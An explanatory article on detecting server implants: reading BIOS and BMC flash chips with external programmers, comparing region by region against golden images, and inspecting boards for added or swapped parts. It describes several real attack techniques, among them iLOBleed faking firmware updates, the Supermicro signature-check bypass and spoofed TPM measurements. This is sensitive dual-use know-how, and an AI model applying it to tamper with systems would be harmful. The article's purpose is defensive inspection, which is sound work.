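# Detecting server implants by reading flash chips externally and inspecting circuit boards

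## Why check a server from outside?

A server implant is code or hardware secretly added to a server to gain access to it or control over it. Most security software looks for malicious code in the operating system and the programs that run on it. An implant can also be below the operating system, in the chips that start the machine or on the wiring between them, where that software can detect little or nothing. To check there, inspectors take the server out of service, open the case, copy the contents of its memory chips with their own equipment, and compare its circuit boards with boards they trust. This is slower than a software scan, but has the advantage that none of the server's own code has to run.

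### Firmware and flash chips

Firmware is software that a device stores on its own chips and that runs before or beneath the operating system. When a server starts, its main processors first run firmware called the BIOS (or, in newer machines, its successor, UEFI), which sets up the memory, finds the disks and loads the operating system. This firmware is usually stored in SPI flash, a small memory chip, often with only eight pins, that other chips read over a serial connection called the Serial Peripheral Interface. Flash keeps its contents without power, and firmware updates and many attacks depend on the server being able to rewrite it.

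BIOS firmware runs early in startup, so it can compromise every component that starts after it, according to *Defeating Signed BIOS Enforcement*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE. The BIOS also sets up System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode of x86 processors, so whoever controls the BIOS can put code there too. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious code from the BIOS, because the BIOS is stored on a flash chip separate from the disk.

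An attacker may not need to open the server's case. In October 2026 a flaw became public in EDK II, the open-source code that most manufacturers use to build their server firmware. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, gives its severity as 9.5 out of 10. The flaw lets an attacker run code before the operating system starts and before defences such as signed boot take effect. This code runs only once, but it can allow other code to run at every start. The flaw is 18 years old, and the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

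### The baseboard management controller

Nearly every server board carries a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, watch its screen and install an operating system remotely. The BMC has its own firmware, operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. It also has its own flash chip. It boots as soon as the server receives mains power, before the main computer it manages, called the host, has run any firmware, and it keeps running after the host shuts down. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) notes that only cutting the power stops it.

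The BMC appeals to attackers because of what it can reach. *Modchips of the State*, the annotated transcript of a talk at the 35C3 hacker conference, lists its connections. The BMC has its own network port or shares the host's. It can imitate a USB drive, so that the host boots from a virtual disk. On many boards it is wired to the host's SPI flash for remote firmware updates. It is also connected to PCIe, the fast internal bus, through which it can read and write the host's memory directly. Moore describes a 16-megabyte window onto host memory on one HPE controller, the iLO 4, that requires no software on the host and is invisible to the host's operating system. Researchers used it in 2019 to recover the keys of the NotPetya malware from a locked machine. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (Wood, 2018), Rob Wood of the security firm NCC Group calls the BMC "the most privileged security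 domain in the system".

The NSA (2023) also warned that an intruder could use a BMC to disable security features, alter data on attached disks and spread implants across a network. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency that issued the guidance with the NSA, added that owners often overlook basic protections such as strong credentials and firmware updates. Moore found 83,659 BMCs answering on the public internet in 2026.

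Keeping the BMC on a private network helps, but malicious code can still reach it from the host. SecurityWeek reported that one implant could infect HP's controller through the server's operating system even with the controller's own network cable unplugged. ASPEED shipped two widely used controller chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, with internal bridges switched on. Moore explains that these bridges let anyone with full rights on the host read and write all of the BMC's memory and reach the circuit that drives its flash.

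### The other boards in an AI server

An AI server contains several boards besides the motherboard, which holds the main processors and the BMC. The GPU baseboard carries the accelerators that do the heavy computation. Network cards link the server to the rest of the cluster, and some of them are DPUs (data processing units), which have their own processors and operating system. Power supplies also have small controllers. *Modchips of the State* says that "pretty much any device more complex than a resistor has firmware".

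Moore describes a management bus that connects the BMC to the network cards, power supplies, GPUs and backplane. The BMC requests a description from each part, and nothing on that path authenticates the reply. An attacker would need only a counterfeit part or a second-hand riser card to get onto the bus. Finding the BMC and BIOS flash clean therefore leaves most of the machine's firmware unexamined. An inspection's coverage is how many servers it examines, and how many chips and parts within each server.

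### Why the server's own word is not enough

Checking the firmware version that a server reports can miss an implant, because the implant can fake the version number. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz found one that does this, called iLOBleed, inside the firmware of HP's iLO controllers, where the attackers had disguised it as one of the firmware's own modules. When an administrator tried to install an update, which would have removed the implant, iLOBleed blocked the update, simulated it and displayed the new version number, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). It also produced the right messages and logs. But HP had redesigned the controller's web pages in the meantime, so an infected machine showed a new version number on pages of the old design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* treats that mismatch as a useful sign of infection, though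 the attackers could have avoided it by copying the new pages.

A cryptographic hash is better evidence than a version number only if the code that computes it can be trusted. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the fingerprint. *BIOS Chronomancy* (Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2013) studied a Dell laptop in which the first part of the firmware hashed the BIOS at start-up and passed the result to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores such measurements and signs them on request. The researchers changed 51 bytes of the measuring code so that it replayed the hash of a clean BIOS. The TPM stored that hash, so anyone who queried the machine would receive a false measurement with a genuine signature, as Butterworth explained in a talk at Purdue University. A companion program survived an attempt to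 overwrite the infected firmware with a clean image.

That experiment is old, and it worked because the measuring code sat in rewritable flash, as it did in every such design the team had seen. The usual remedy is to anchor the measurement in something harder to change. The security blogger mjg59 (2023) argues in *Roots of Trust are difficult* that checking what ran requires a signed statement from the root of trust, the component on which every later check in the start-up chain depends, rather than just a report from the operating system. This is a real improvement, but the statement is only as trustworthy as that component and its connections to the rest of the board.

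Ordinary software on the server is even less reliable as a check. It reads a flash chip through the processor, the chipset or the BMC. If malicious firmware started first and controls part of that path, it can return a clean firmware image instead of the chip's real contents. An external programmer, a device that reads or writes a flash chip directly, avoids that path by sending its own commands to the chip while the server's processors stay idle. The inspector still has to trust the programmer and the flash chip, but not the code under suspicion.

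### Four kinds of implant

What an inspector should look for depends on what the attacker changed.

The simplest implant is modified firmware on a genuine chip, as with iLOBleed. Wood considers this the easiest attack when a BMC does not verify its firmware, because it needs no added hardware. An examiner can check for it from outside by copying the flash with an external programmer and comparing the copy with a trusted one.

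An attacker can also replace a whole chip. Counterfeiters already do this for money. *Modchips of the State* describes fake FTDI serial chips that have the same markings as the real ones but completely different circuits inside, which could hold a backdoor. To detect a replaced chip from outside, inspectors compare the server's components with the manufacturer's list of approved parts, the bill of materials, and use close photographs and electrical measurements to catch a good forgery.

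The attacker may instead leave every original chip in place and add a part. The most worrying addition is an interposer, which sits between two chips and can read or change the data passing between them. Wood notes that some microcontroller packages are as small as 1.5 millimetres, so one would fit almost anywhere on a board. An interposer can alter firmware as it leaves the flash chip, so a copy of the flash may look clean. The outside check for added parts is to compare the board with a trusted one using a camera, X-rays and electrical measurements.

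The last possibility is a chip altered inside its silicon. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on circuit boards, why this is rarer than tampering with a board. The features an attacker must change are a hundred to a million times smaller on a chip, and the attacker may first have to understand a design with more than a billion transistors. Many designers therefore don't plan for chip tampering, though the researchers accept it as a realistic threat to critical systems that face a state attacker. Outside checks can do little to detect it beyond looking for anomalies in a running chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

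### Seeding and interdiction

Attackers have two main opportunities to add implants before a server reaches its owner. They can add them during manufacture, which is called seeding, or intercept chosen shipments on the way to the customer, which is called interdiction.

Seeding can put implants in every board in a production run, which may be thousands. *Modchips of the State* observes that motherboard factories usually do not know where each board will end up, so the implants also go to customers who were never targets and who might find them. The attacker also has to get past the factory's own checks. Extra holes or copper traces would show up when an optical scanner compares the bare board with its design file, and a part buried between the layers might disturb the electrical tests. It is easier to imagine a narrower form of seeding that uses the reels that supply components to assembly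 machines. One company told the speaker that, without its own supervisor on site, the factory was certain to load the reels with cheap salvaged parts. A reel of doctored parts would affect only the boards assembled from it.

Interdiction affects one shipment, perhaps only a few servers. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco network switches, opened the boxes, installed implants, and resealed the boxes before sending them on. The speaker in *Modchips of the State* thinks interdiction suits a spy agency much better than seeding does, because it confines the implant to one target and makes the culprit hard to identify if someone finds the implant.

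An inspector who opens a single server will encounter an implant that is on every board, but will almost certainly miss one that is on three boards in ten thousand. The implant on every board is harder to recognize, however. If the attacker changed the design before fabrication, the implant looks like any other component, and hardly anyone without the original design files could pick it out. Wood argues that someone who modifies a finished board generally has to attach the implant with wires that a trained inspector can see, unless it replaces an existing part.

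### Golden references

Nearly all of these checks compare a server's firmware or circuit board with one that the inspector believes to be genuine. The reference firmware copy is called a golden image, and the reference circuit board is called a golden board.

In 2018, after a disputed Bloomberg report of malicious chips on Supermicro motherboards, the security researcher Sophia D'Antoine took one of the company's boards apart, as *Modchips of the State* recounts. D'Antoine found printed labels that did not match the parts, and a component where there should have been a test point. An X-ray showed that the component was a harmless inductor. Manufacturers often leave spare pads on a board so that one design can serve several models, and an outsider has no easy way to tell an intended oddity from a malicious one. Datasheets do not help much because, as Harrison and colleagues note, they rarely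 specify a chip's texture or markings closely enough to judge a part by, and they allow wide tolerances on its dimensions.

A golden reference solves that problem, but the buyer needs a reason to trust the reference. For firmware, the reference is usually the manufacturer's published file, so the buyer must trust the manufacturer and the route by which the file arrived. For boards, Harrison and colleagues see two ways to obtain a reference: model the board from detailed knowledge of its design, or measure a sample that is already trusted. Few buyers know enough about the design to model it. To get a trusted sample, a buyer could pay to have a few boards assembled under its own supervision from parts it supplied, or could take a board from the same delivery and hope that it is clean. That hope is reasonable against interdiction, particularly if the reference came by a different route, but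 it may be worthless against seeding, because the reference can carry the same implant as the suspect board and the two will match.

An inspector can also measure a server on arrival and compare later measurements with the first. This keeps differences between units from affecting the comparison, but it can only reveal changes made after the first measurement.

A server can match a genuine golden image and still be vulnerable. The EDK II flaw was in the manufacturers' own firmware for 18 years, so a server open to that attack would have matched its reference byte for byte. Wood suggests that an attacker might prefer to exploit such weaknesses by leaving a server on an authentic but outdated version with known vulnerabilities, because this looks like ordinary neglect. An inspector who accepts any authentic version would pass that server.

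## How is a firmware chip read with an external programmer?

External programmers are common repair-shop tools that copy a flash chip without running the server's own code. DediProg's *SF600Plus-G2 SPI NOR Flash Programmer* costs $350, and hobbyists use much cheaper adapters. Many hobbyists run flashrom, a free program that can identify, read and write flash chips through dozens of programmers.

### Finding and connecting the chip

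The inspector first unplugs every power supply, because the BMC stays on and keeps using its flash when the server is only switched off.

The inspector next has to find the chip. A BIOS or BMC flash chip is often a black rectangle with eight or sixteen metal legs, but some packages have only flat pads or a grid of solder balls underneath. There may also be more chips than expected. For example, one management module from the manufacturer Flex has two 64-megabyte chips for the BIOS and two 256-megabyte chips for the BMC. An inspector should read all four, since an implant could be in a backup copy that the server isn't using.

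The markings on the package give the maker and part number, and the part's datasheet gives the capacity, pin layout and supply voltage. Macronix's MX66L1G45G and MX66U1G45G differ by one letter and both hold 128 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), but the first runs at about 3 volts and the second at 1.8. Too high a voltage can destroy the chip and the evidence on it. According to flashrom's *Manual page*, one programmer's driver aborts if none of its voltages suits the chip it has detected. The popular CH341A adapter has no voltage setting in flashrom, so its user has to match the voltage to the chip manually.

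A programmer can connect to the chip in three common ways. Some boards have a header, a row of pins with a label such as "ISP" or "SPI", that a cable plugs onto. Otherwise, a spring-loaded clip can grip the chip's legs. flashrom's *In-System Programming* prices these clips at $20 to $50. If neither works, a technician desolders the chip and places it in a socket. DediProg sells sockets for chips as small as 1.5 millimetres square, and for packages that a clip cannot grip because they have pads or solder balls instead of legs.

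### The signal lines and the read command

A typical eight-pin chip has these connections:

| Line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| VCC and GND | Supply voltage and ground |
| CS (chip select) | Activates the chip when the programmer pulls it to a low voltage |
| CLK (clock) | Sets the pace, one bit per tick on each data line |
| MOSI | Carries commands and addresses to the chip |
| MISO | Carries data back from the chip |
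| WP (write protect) | Helps to block unwanted changes |
| HOLD | Pauses a transfer |

flashrom's *Misc notes and advice* says to connect every input pin, including WP and HOLD, which seem optional for a simple read. An unconnected HOLD pin can drift to a low voltage and halt the transfer. The faster "quad" mode uses WP and HOLD as extra data lines to transfer four bits per clock cycle.

Before copying anything, the programmer reads the chip's identification code. It pulls the chip-select (CS) pin low and sends the command byte 0x9F (the prefix 0x marks a number in base 16), and the chip returns a short code for its maker and model. In *log ch341a MT25QL512*, from the open-source boot firmware project coreboot, a 64 MiB Micron chip returned a code beginning 0x20, 0xba. If the code doesn't match the chip's markings, the wiring may be bad, or someone may have relabelled or replaced the chip.

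The basic read command is 0x03, followed by a three-byte address. The chip then sends the byte at that address and each byte after it for as long as the programmer supplies a clock signal. Three bytes can address only 2^24 bytes (16 MiB), so larger chips need a four-byte address. If the software uses three-byte addresses on a larger chip, it may copy the first 16 MiB repeatedly and produce a file that has the right length but lacks the rest of the chip's data.

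The inspector reads the whole chip at least twice and compares the files byte by byte. If they match, the inspector computes a hash and records it with the server's serial number, the chip's position and the date. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm the file has not changed.

Matching copies show only that the reading was repeatable. If the clip misses the data pin, the programmer can read the same value for every byte both times. Refitting the clip between reads helps, as does checking the file's contents. In *Tales from Firmware Camp*, jessfraz describes reading the BMC flash of a Supermicro board. The copy contained the word "linux", boot commands and network addresses, which a faulty connection is unlikely to have produced.

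Even a good copy made with flashrom may be incomplete, because some flash chips have a separate area that flashrom cannot read. This area holds from a few bytes to a few hundred, and the manufacturer or owner can write to it only once. flashrom prints a warning when it detects a chip that has one.

### What goes wrong when the chip stays on the board

Most of the trouble comes from everything else that shares the chip's wires.

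The programmer supplies power to the flash through its VCC pin. On many boards that pin also connects to other chips, so the programmer has to power part of the motherboard as well, and the voltage sags and reads fail. In *SOIC8 test clip*, on the flashrom mailing list, a helper named Nico wrote that very low clock speeds and a good power supply get around most such problems. A simple way to check for a sag is to measure the voltage at the programmer's pins before and after attaching the clip.

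Partly powered neighbouring components can also start up and drive the data lines themselves. In *flashrom not "seeing" W25Q128FV*, Yaron describes a case where the line carrying commands to the chip reached only about half the supply voltage, and two different programmers almost always failed to find the chip. Intel chipsets are especially awkward because they contain a small controller, the Management Engine, that itself reads and writes the flash.

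One remedy is to disconnect the programmer's VCC wire, power the board normally, and hold the board in reset so that no other chip accesses the flash. On some Intel chipsets a steady reset signal doesn't work, and flashrom advises pulsing the reset line repeatedly instead. Other people remove all power before connecting the programmer. In coreboot's *your preferred method for supplying power to chip for RPi spi flashing*, one contributor switched to this because the powered method never worked for them on modern machines. The chipset always seemed to be driving the lines.

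The powered method also risks running the suspect firmware during the read if the reset doesn't hold.

Poor contact and long wires cause a different fault, in which the programmer detects the chip but repeated copies of its contents differ. The electrical pulses arrive too distorted for the receiver to distinguish ones from zeros reliably. The flashrom project recommends wires shorter than 20 centimetres, a slower clock, and a small capacitor beside the chip to steady its power supply.

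At a hackathon in 2019, the team easily copied the 16-megabyte BMC flash on the Supermicro board. They then wrote new firmware to it, but after several attempts they could no longer write, because the BMC was using the flash and only one device can access the chip at a time. When the board was unpowered, it drew more current than their programmer could supply. They desoldered the chip and fitted a switch that could connect it to either the board or the programmer. When they wrote the original firmware back and read it out, the copy didn't match because they had written it too fast. At the slowest setting, it matched. An inspector only reads the chip and so would avoid some of these problems, but the shared bus and the power drain affect reading too.

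### Reading through the server's own processor

flashrom can also copy the BIOS flash without a programmer. In its "internal" mode it runs as an ordinary program on the server and asks the chipset to fetch the data. This needs no tools, and an administrator could do it across a whole cluster overnight. The resulting file looks the same as one from a clip.

A read made through the chipset may also be incomplete, because the chipset can block reads of some regions of the flash. In flashrom's *Intel QS77 / Eon EN25QH64*, the chipset had locked the Management Engine's region, about a fifth of an 8 MiB chip. The chipset enforces that lock, so an external programmer, which bypasses the chipset, can normally read the region.

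The more serious weakness of internal readers is that malicious firmware can forge the copy. *Copernicus 2* (Kovah, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) showed that this was possible with internal readers, including flashrom. It also presented a reader that runs in a protected mode of Intel processors while the malicious code is suspended. This is an improvement, but it still relies on the processor and on Intel's signed code.

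An internal read is therefore useful as an easy first check. A bad result is worth investigating, since few implants would alter a read in a way that exposes them, but a clean result does little to rule out a capable attacker. An internal copy can also be compared with an external copy of the same chip. If the two differ in a region that should never change, either something between the flash and the operating system is altering the data or one of the reads is faulty.

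### How long a read takes

The minimum time to read a chip is the number of bits it holds divided by the speed of the data line. A 64 MiB chip holds 536,870,912 bits, so reading it over one data line at 20 MHz takes at least about 27 seconds. Four data lines at the same speed would bring the minimum below 7 seconds.

Read times vary widely between programmers. DediProg publishes times for its own models using four data lines, and a post on the coreboot mailing list reports a timed read with the CH341A, whose clock runs at a fixed 2 MHz.

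| Programmer | Chip size | Time for one read |
|---|---|---|
| DediProg SF600Plus-G2 | 64 MiB | 13.8 seconds |
| DediProg SF700 | 64 MiB | 26.1 seconds |
| DediProg SF600 and SF600Plus | 64 MiB | 29.6 seconds |
| DediProg SF600Plus-G2 | 128 MiB | 26.2 seconds |
| CH341A | 0.5 MiB | 4.5 seconds |

The CH341A took about twice as long as expected from its clock speed. At that rate, reading a 64 MiB chip once would take nearly ten minutes, and reading it twice would take nearly twenty.

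A fast clock does not guarantee a fast read. Amelkin (2015), in *performance of flashrom (with FT2232H)*, found that an adapter with a 30 MHz clock took "painfully long" to read 16 megabytes. An oscilloscope showed bursts of data lasting about 150 microseconds, separated by gaps of 2 to 7 milliseconds. A later message on the flashrom mailing list traced the gaps to the software, which requested only 256 bytes at a time, and to USB, where each request must wait for a time slot. A 64 MiB chip needs 262,144 such requests, so a 3-millisecond wait for each adds about 13 minutes. Those messages are a decade old and the software has changed since, but timing a full read is still a better way to choose equipment than relying on the advertised clock speed.

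With a good programmer, two reads of a 64 MiB chip take less than half a minute. Unplugging the server, sliding it out of the rack, opening it, seating the clip and putting everything back takes far longer, so this handling will account for most of the labour across a cluster.

### Which chips in an AI server can an inspector reach?

An AI server stores firmware for many components besides the BIOS and BMC. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, published in August 2026, has 21 entries for one server, several of which cover more than one chip. Fifteen are for the part of the machine that holds the motherboard, including the BIOS, the BMC, network cards, PCIe switches, power supplies, disks and the TPM. These fifteen also include several CPLDs, small programmable logic chips that handle jobs such as switching on power in the right order, and two ERoTs, root-of-trust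 chips that guard the BIOS and BMC firmware. The other six are for the GPU tray: the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, the network chips, an FPGA (a larger programmable logic chip), another ERoT and a second management controller.

NVIDIA's guide gives version numbers but not where each chip stores its code, so an inspector would need board drawings or a sample to take apart.

| Firmware | Usual location | Can an SPI programmer copy it? |
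|---|---|---|
| BIOS and BMC | Separate flash chips | Yes, by header, clip or socket |
| GPUs, NVSwitches, network chips, PCIe switches | Separate flash near the main chip | Often, once the inspector can get to it |
| FPGA | Separate flash or memory inside the chip | Depends on the model |
| CPLDs and power supplies | Memory inside the chip or its microcontroller | No; reading needs a debug port, which the maker may have locked |
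| TPM and ERoTs | Protected memory, sometimes with external flash | Mostly no |
| Disks | The disk's own storage | No; it needs tools specific to the disk |
| Operating system of a BlueField-3 network card | Storage on the card | No; it needs a different reader |

Only the BIOS and BMC firmware is easy to read with an external programmer. These two hold much of the code. For one NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA gives firmware file sizes of 65 megabytes for the BMC, 17 megabytes for the BIOS, 11 megabytes for the FPGA and 225 kilobytes for an ERoT. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a change to the ERoT firmware could undermine the checks on everything the chip guards.

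Flash chips for the GPUs and network chips are often physically hard to reach. Heat sinks cover large parts of these boards, and liquid-cooled servers use cold plates, which are metal blocks with coolant running through them. To reach a flash chip underneath, a technician may have to drain or disconnect the cooling, lift the plate and replace the heat-conducting material afterwards, which risks damaging a very expensive part. There are also many such chips. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists four ConnectX-8 network chips and a BlueField-3 card in each node of its GB300 system. The racks also have firmware outside the servers, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* includes separate versions for the switch trays and the power shelves.

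A programmer can copy encrypted flash as easily as unencrypted flash, but without the key the inspector can't tell what the code does. Comparing two copies taken at different times can still show whether the contents changed.

### Reading without taking the server apart

Newer server designs make the most important chips easier to reach. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, has a standard called DC-SCM that moves the BMC and related security parts from the motherboard to a plug-in card. Antmicro (2025) released an open-source design for such a card, and Cloudflare developed one with Lenovo. The DGX B300 appears to use one too, since NVIDIA's firmware list includes a "CPLD DC-SCM". An inspector can remove the card and read its flash on a bench, away from the host's processors and power circuits. The BMC is on the card, though, so it can still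 interfere with the read. The card holds the BIOS flash only if the manufacturer put it there, as Flex did.

Another approach is to give a separate chip on the board its own access to the flash. Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* describes a security chip that sits between the boot flash and the processor and is meant to verify the firmware from the first instruction. It is an interposer in exactly the position an attacker would want. Flex's module has a root-of-trust chip that monitors and filters traffic on the flash lines while the server runs. Chips like these could hash the flash of every server in a cluster without anyone opening a case, if the manufacturer lets the owner request the result. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, aims to standardise a connector for adding such a chip to a DC-SCM card, which could let a buyer install one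 from a supplier it trusts.

NVIDIA's System Management Agent, a separate processor on some server boards whose functions include writing firmware to other components, can also copy a flash chip. In *New NV_SMA_SPI programmer*, Chen (2025) asked the flashrom developers in August 2025 to add support for the agent, mainly for use by BMCs in data centres. An NVIDIA engineer posting as Kai then published a log in which flashrom read a 128 MiB chip through the agent, without a clip. At the default clock of 1.875 MHz, the transfer alone would take at least nine and a half minutes, but it needs no technician, and many servers could do it at once.

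However, the agent has its own firmware, and in the use Chen describes, the BMC issues the commands and receives the data. A compromised BMC could therefore alter the copy, just as a compromised BIOS can alter an internal read. The method is more independent when it reads other components' flash than when it reads the BMC's own. An inspector could test it by also reading the chips in a few randomly chosen servers with a clip and checking that the two copies match.

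## How is the copy compared with a trusted image?

A hash of the copy almost never matches the manufacturer's hash, even on an untouched server. Besides the firmware, the chip holds the server's serial number, its network addresses, the administrator's settings, and logs of past starts and updates, so the hash differs on every machine.

The manufacturer's download usually isn't a copy of the whole chip. It may contain only the parts that an update replaces, inside a wrapper that the update program removes. Many manufacturers publish a hash of the download, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recommends checking it before any update. A match shows that the file arrived intact, but the inspector can't compare that hash with the chip because it covers the download, not the chip's full contents.

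Reading through the firmware to look for malicious code would take far too long. In *Broken Trust*, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) measured the amount of code with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. A laptop's UEFI firmware came to 7.1 million lines and a BMC's to 8.9 million, compared with 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel. An inspector therefore needs a comparison that accounts for the expected differences and leaves a short list of unexpected ones.

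### What is on a host flash chip?

On an Intel server, the chip that holds the BIOS usually holds several other things too. A log on coreboot's ticket site shows the layout of a 64 MiB chip on a board with Intel's Emmitsburg chipset (a KiB is 1,024 bytes):

| Region | Size | Usual contents | Same on every server of that model and version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 4 KiB | Map of the chip and access rights | Yes |
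| Network | 8 KiB | Settings for a built-in network port, including its address | No |
| Management Engine | 49,076 KiB | Code and data for Intel's built-in controller | Code yes, data no |
| Platform data | 64 KiB | Whatever the manufacturer chooses to store | Varies |
| BIOS | 16,384 KiB | UEFI programs and settings | Programs yes, settings no |

The map also has a slot for a BMC region, which this board leaves unused.

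The descriptor, though tiny, must match the trusted image exactly. It records which parts of the machine may read and write each flash region, so a few altered bytes could let malicious code on the host rewrite a region it could not write to before.

The BIOS region contains both code and settings. On this board, the chipset blocks writing to most of the region but leaves a gap of 1,088 KiB writable. The BIOS probably keeps its settings there, since it must be able to change them. The code on either side consists of many separate programs, or modules, which an inspector can check one at a time. UEFI firmware usually contains dozens or even hundreds of modules, according to *Needles in a haystack* (2019), a study by the security company ESET.

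### What is on a BMC flash chip?

A BMC's flash chip is laid out more like the disk of a small Linux computer. OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for these controllers, divides the chip into a bootloader that starts the machine, a Linux kernel, a read-only file system that holds the programs, and a writable area. The sizes below for the smallest and largest chips come from *phosphor*, a change to OpenBMC's build code, and the sizes for the 64 MiB chip come from FreeBSD's *openbmc-flash-layout-64.dtsi* (2020).

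| Part | 32 MiB chip | 64 MiB chip | 128 MiB chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 384 KiB | 896 KiB | 896 KiB |
| Bootloader settings | 128 KiB | 128 KiB | 128 KiB |
| Kernel | 4,352 KiB | 9 MiB | 9 MiB |
| Read-only file system | 23,808 KiB | 32 MiB | 86 MiB |
| Writable area | 4 MiB | 22 MiB | 32 MiB |

The bootloader, kernel and read-only file system should be identical on every BMC of the same model and version. The writable area differs because it holds network addresses, user accounts and the keys that identify the BMC to people who log in remotely.

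The inspector should still check the writable area. By default, OpenBMC lays it over the entire read-only file system, and where both contain a file of the same name, the BMC uses the writable one. An attacker could replace almost any program this way without changing the read-only part. *Modchips of the State* describes a similar weakness in a Supermicro BMC, where a start-up script runs a network settings file from the writable area as if it were a program. The speaker exploited it with an implant on the wiring, which leaves the flash contents unchanged, but an attacker could also write such a file to the chip. The inspector should list the files in the writable area and look closely at any program, any script, and any file that replaces a read-only one.

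Some OpenBMC systems use a storage layer called UBI, which spreads writes over a larger part of the chip. The same data can then be at different addresses on two healthy chips, so the inspector has to reassemble the file systems before hashing them.

### Comparing region by region

The inspector finds a reference image for the exact model and firmware version, then splits the copy and the reference into regions at the same boundaries. flashrom can save each region as a separate file, using boundaries from the Intel descriptor on the chip or from a layout file that the inspector supplies. A layout file taken from the reference is safer, because an attacker who altered the chip may also have altered its descriptor.

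A comparison with a trusted value can miss altered firmware, as happened with Supermicro's X13SEM-F board. Before installing an update, the board's BMC hashed the regions listed in a table inside the update and compared the result with a signed value. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, from the firmware security company Binarly, explains how its researchers changed 512 bytes of the kernel, moved the original bytes into unused space, and edited the table to point to the new location. The BMC hashed the original bytes, accepted the update and later ran the altered kernel. Ivanov reports that Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of fixes to close this and a related set of flaws, finishing in January 2026.

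An inspector who takes the map from the suspect copy could make the same mistake. If the boundaries came from the reference instead, the altered kernel and the edited table would both fail to match. The 512 misplaced bytes would also show up if the inspector checked the unused space. The signed regions in that firmware cover only about 43 of its 64 MiB. Every byte of erased flash is 0xFF, so software can check blank space quickly. Other values there may be harmless remains of an earlier update, but they need an explanation.

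Next, the inspector hashes the regions that should not vary and compares the results with hashes of the same regions in the trusted image. With a modern hash such as SHA-256, the chance that two different regions would match by accident is negligible, so the inspector can treat a region whose hash matches as identical to the trusted one. If the hashes differ, the inspector has to compare smaller pieces of the region.

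BIOS code is compared module by module. CHIPSEC, a free firmware security tool, can list every executable module in a reference image and then check a second image against the list. Both steps work on saved files, so they can run on the inspector's own computer. UEFITool, another free program, displays the modules in a tree that a person can browse. Both tools also unpack compressed modules, which matters because changing one byte of a module can alter much of its compressed form.

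Even a count of modules can reveal an implant. In Firmware Security's *CHIPSEC gets new UEFI whitelist command* (2017), a CHIPSEC developer showed that an image with the DerStarke implant had 279 executables, while the clean image had 276. DerStarke also altered existing modules, which changes their hashes but not the count.

CHIPSEC has a second scan that looks for known bad modules by name, identifier, hash or pattern. It needs no golden image, but it would miss a new implant because, according to CHIPSEC's documentation, it can detect only what its configuration file lists.

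### Handling the data that should differ

The simplest way to handle variable data is to blank it out and hash the rest. Apple's eficheck tool, described in *EFICHECK(8)* in the BSD System Manager's Manual, has a command that overwrites the stored variables in a firmware copy. The tool can then save hashes for each firmware version. This method is easy to automate and should produce few false alarms, but an attacker can hide changes in the blanked-out data.

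A more thorough inspector uses software that can read the format and check each value against a separate record. The serial number should match the label on the case, and the network address should match the delivery papers. The start-up order, the list of trusted signing keys and the signed-boot setting should match the owner's choices. Logs are harder to check because no two are alike, but the software can at least confirm that they have a valid format and contain no programs.

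Data that isn't a program can still be dangerous. Matrosov and Pagani describe LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in how UEFI firmware reads the picture it displays at start-up. A malformed picture can make the firmware run an attacker's code. The attack they outline stores the picture on the disk, so a copy of the flash would not include it. An inspector should still treat any unfamiliar picture in the flash as suspicious.

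### A worked example

In this invented example, an inspector copies the host flash of a server that has an implant and the 64 MiB layout above. The inspector compares the BIOS and Management Engine code with the manufacturer's update file, and the rest of the flash with a copy from a server the inspector already trusts.

The hash of the whole chip doesn't match, as expected. The inspector splits the BIOS region into settings and code and checks each part:

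| Part of the chip | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 4 KiB | Hash matches |
| Network | 8 KiB | Only the address and a checksum differ, and the address is on the label |
| Management Engine | 49,076 KiB | Code matches; stored data differs, as it does between clean servers |
| Platform data | 64 KiB | Only the serial number differs, and it is correct |
| BIOS settings | 1,088 KiB | All values agree with the owner's records |
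| BIOS code | 15,296 KiB | Hash does not match |

The inspector then lists the BIOS modules in both images. The reference has 412 and the copy has 413. Of the copy's modules, 411 are identical to those in the reference, one has a matching name but differs in six bytes, and one is a new 28 KiB module in space that is blank in the reference.

The analyst only has to study these two modules. The new one takes up about 0.04% of the chip. Disassembling the other shows that the six bytes disable a check that would have stopped the new module from loading. A plain byte-by-byte comparison would also have found both changes, but the analyst would have had to pick them out from the differences in the settings and the Management Engine's data.

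If the attacker had only switched off signed boot in the settings, every module would have matched. The inspector would have caught the change by comparing the settings with the owner's records, but would have missed it by blanking out the settings.

### Where does the golden image come from?

An inspector has several ways to get a reference.

**The manufacturer's update file** is usually the best starting point for BIOS and BMC code. Its signature shows that it came from someone with the manufacturer's signing key and that nobody has changed it since. But it may not cover the whole chip. On the Emmitsburg board, a file with only the BIOS region would cover a quarter of the flash.

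For many other components, the buyer may have no published reference. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, demonstrates checks on laptops, servers and disks from several manufacturers. The Seagate disks could return signed hashes of their own firmware. According to the guide, a buyer would ideally compare these with hashes the manufacturer had published, but the project team used values it had received for the demonstration.

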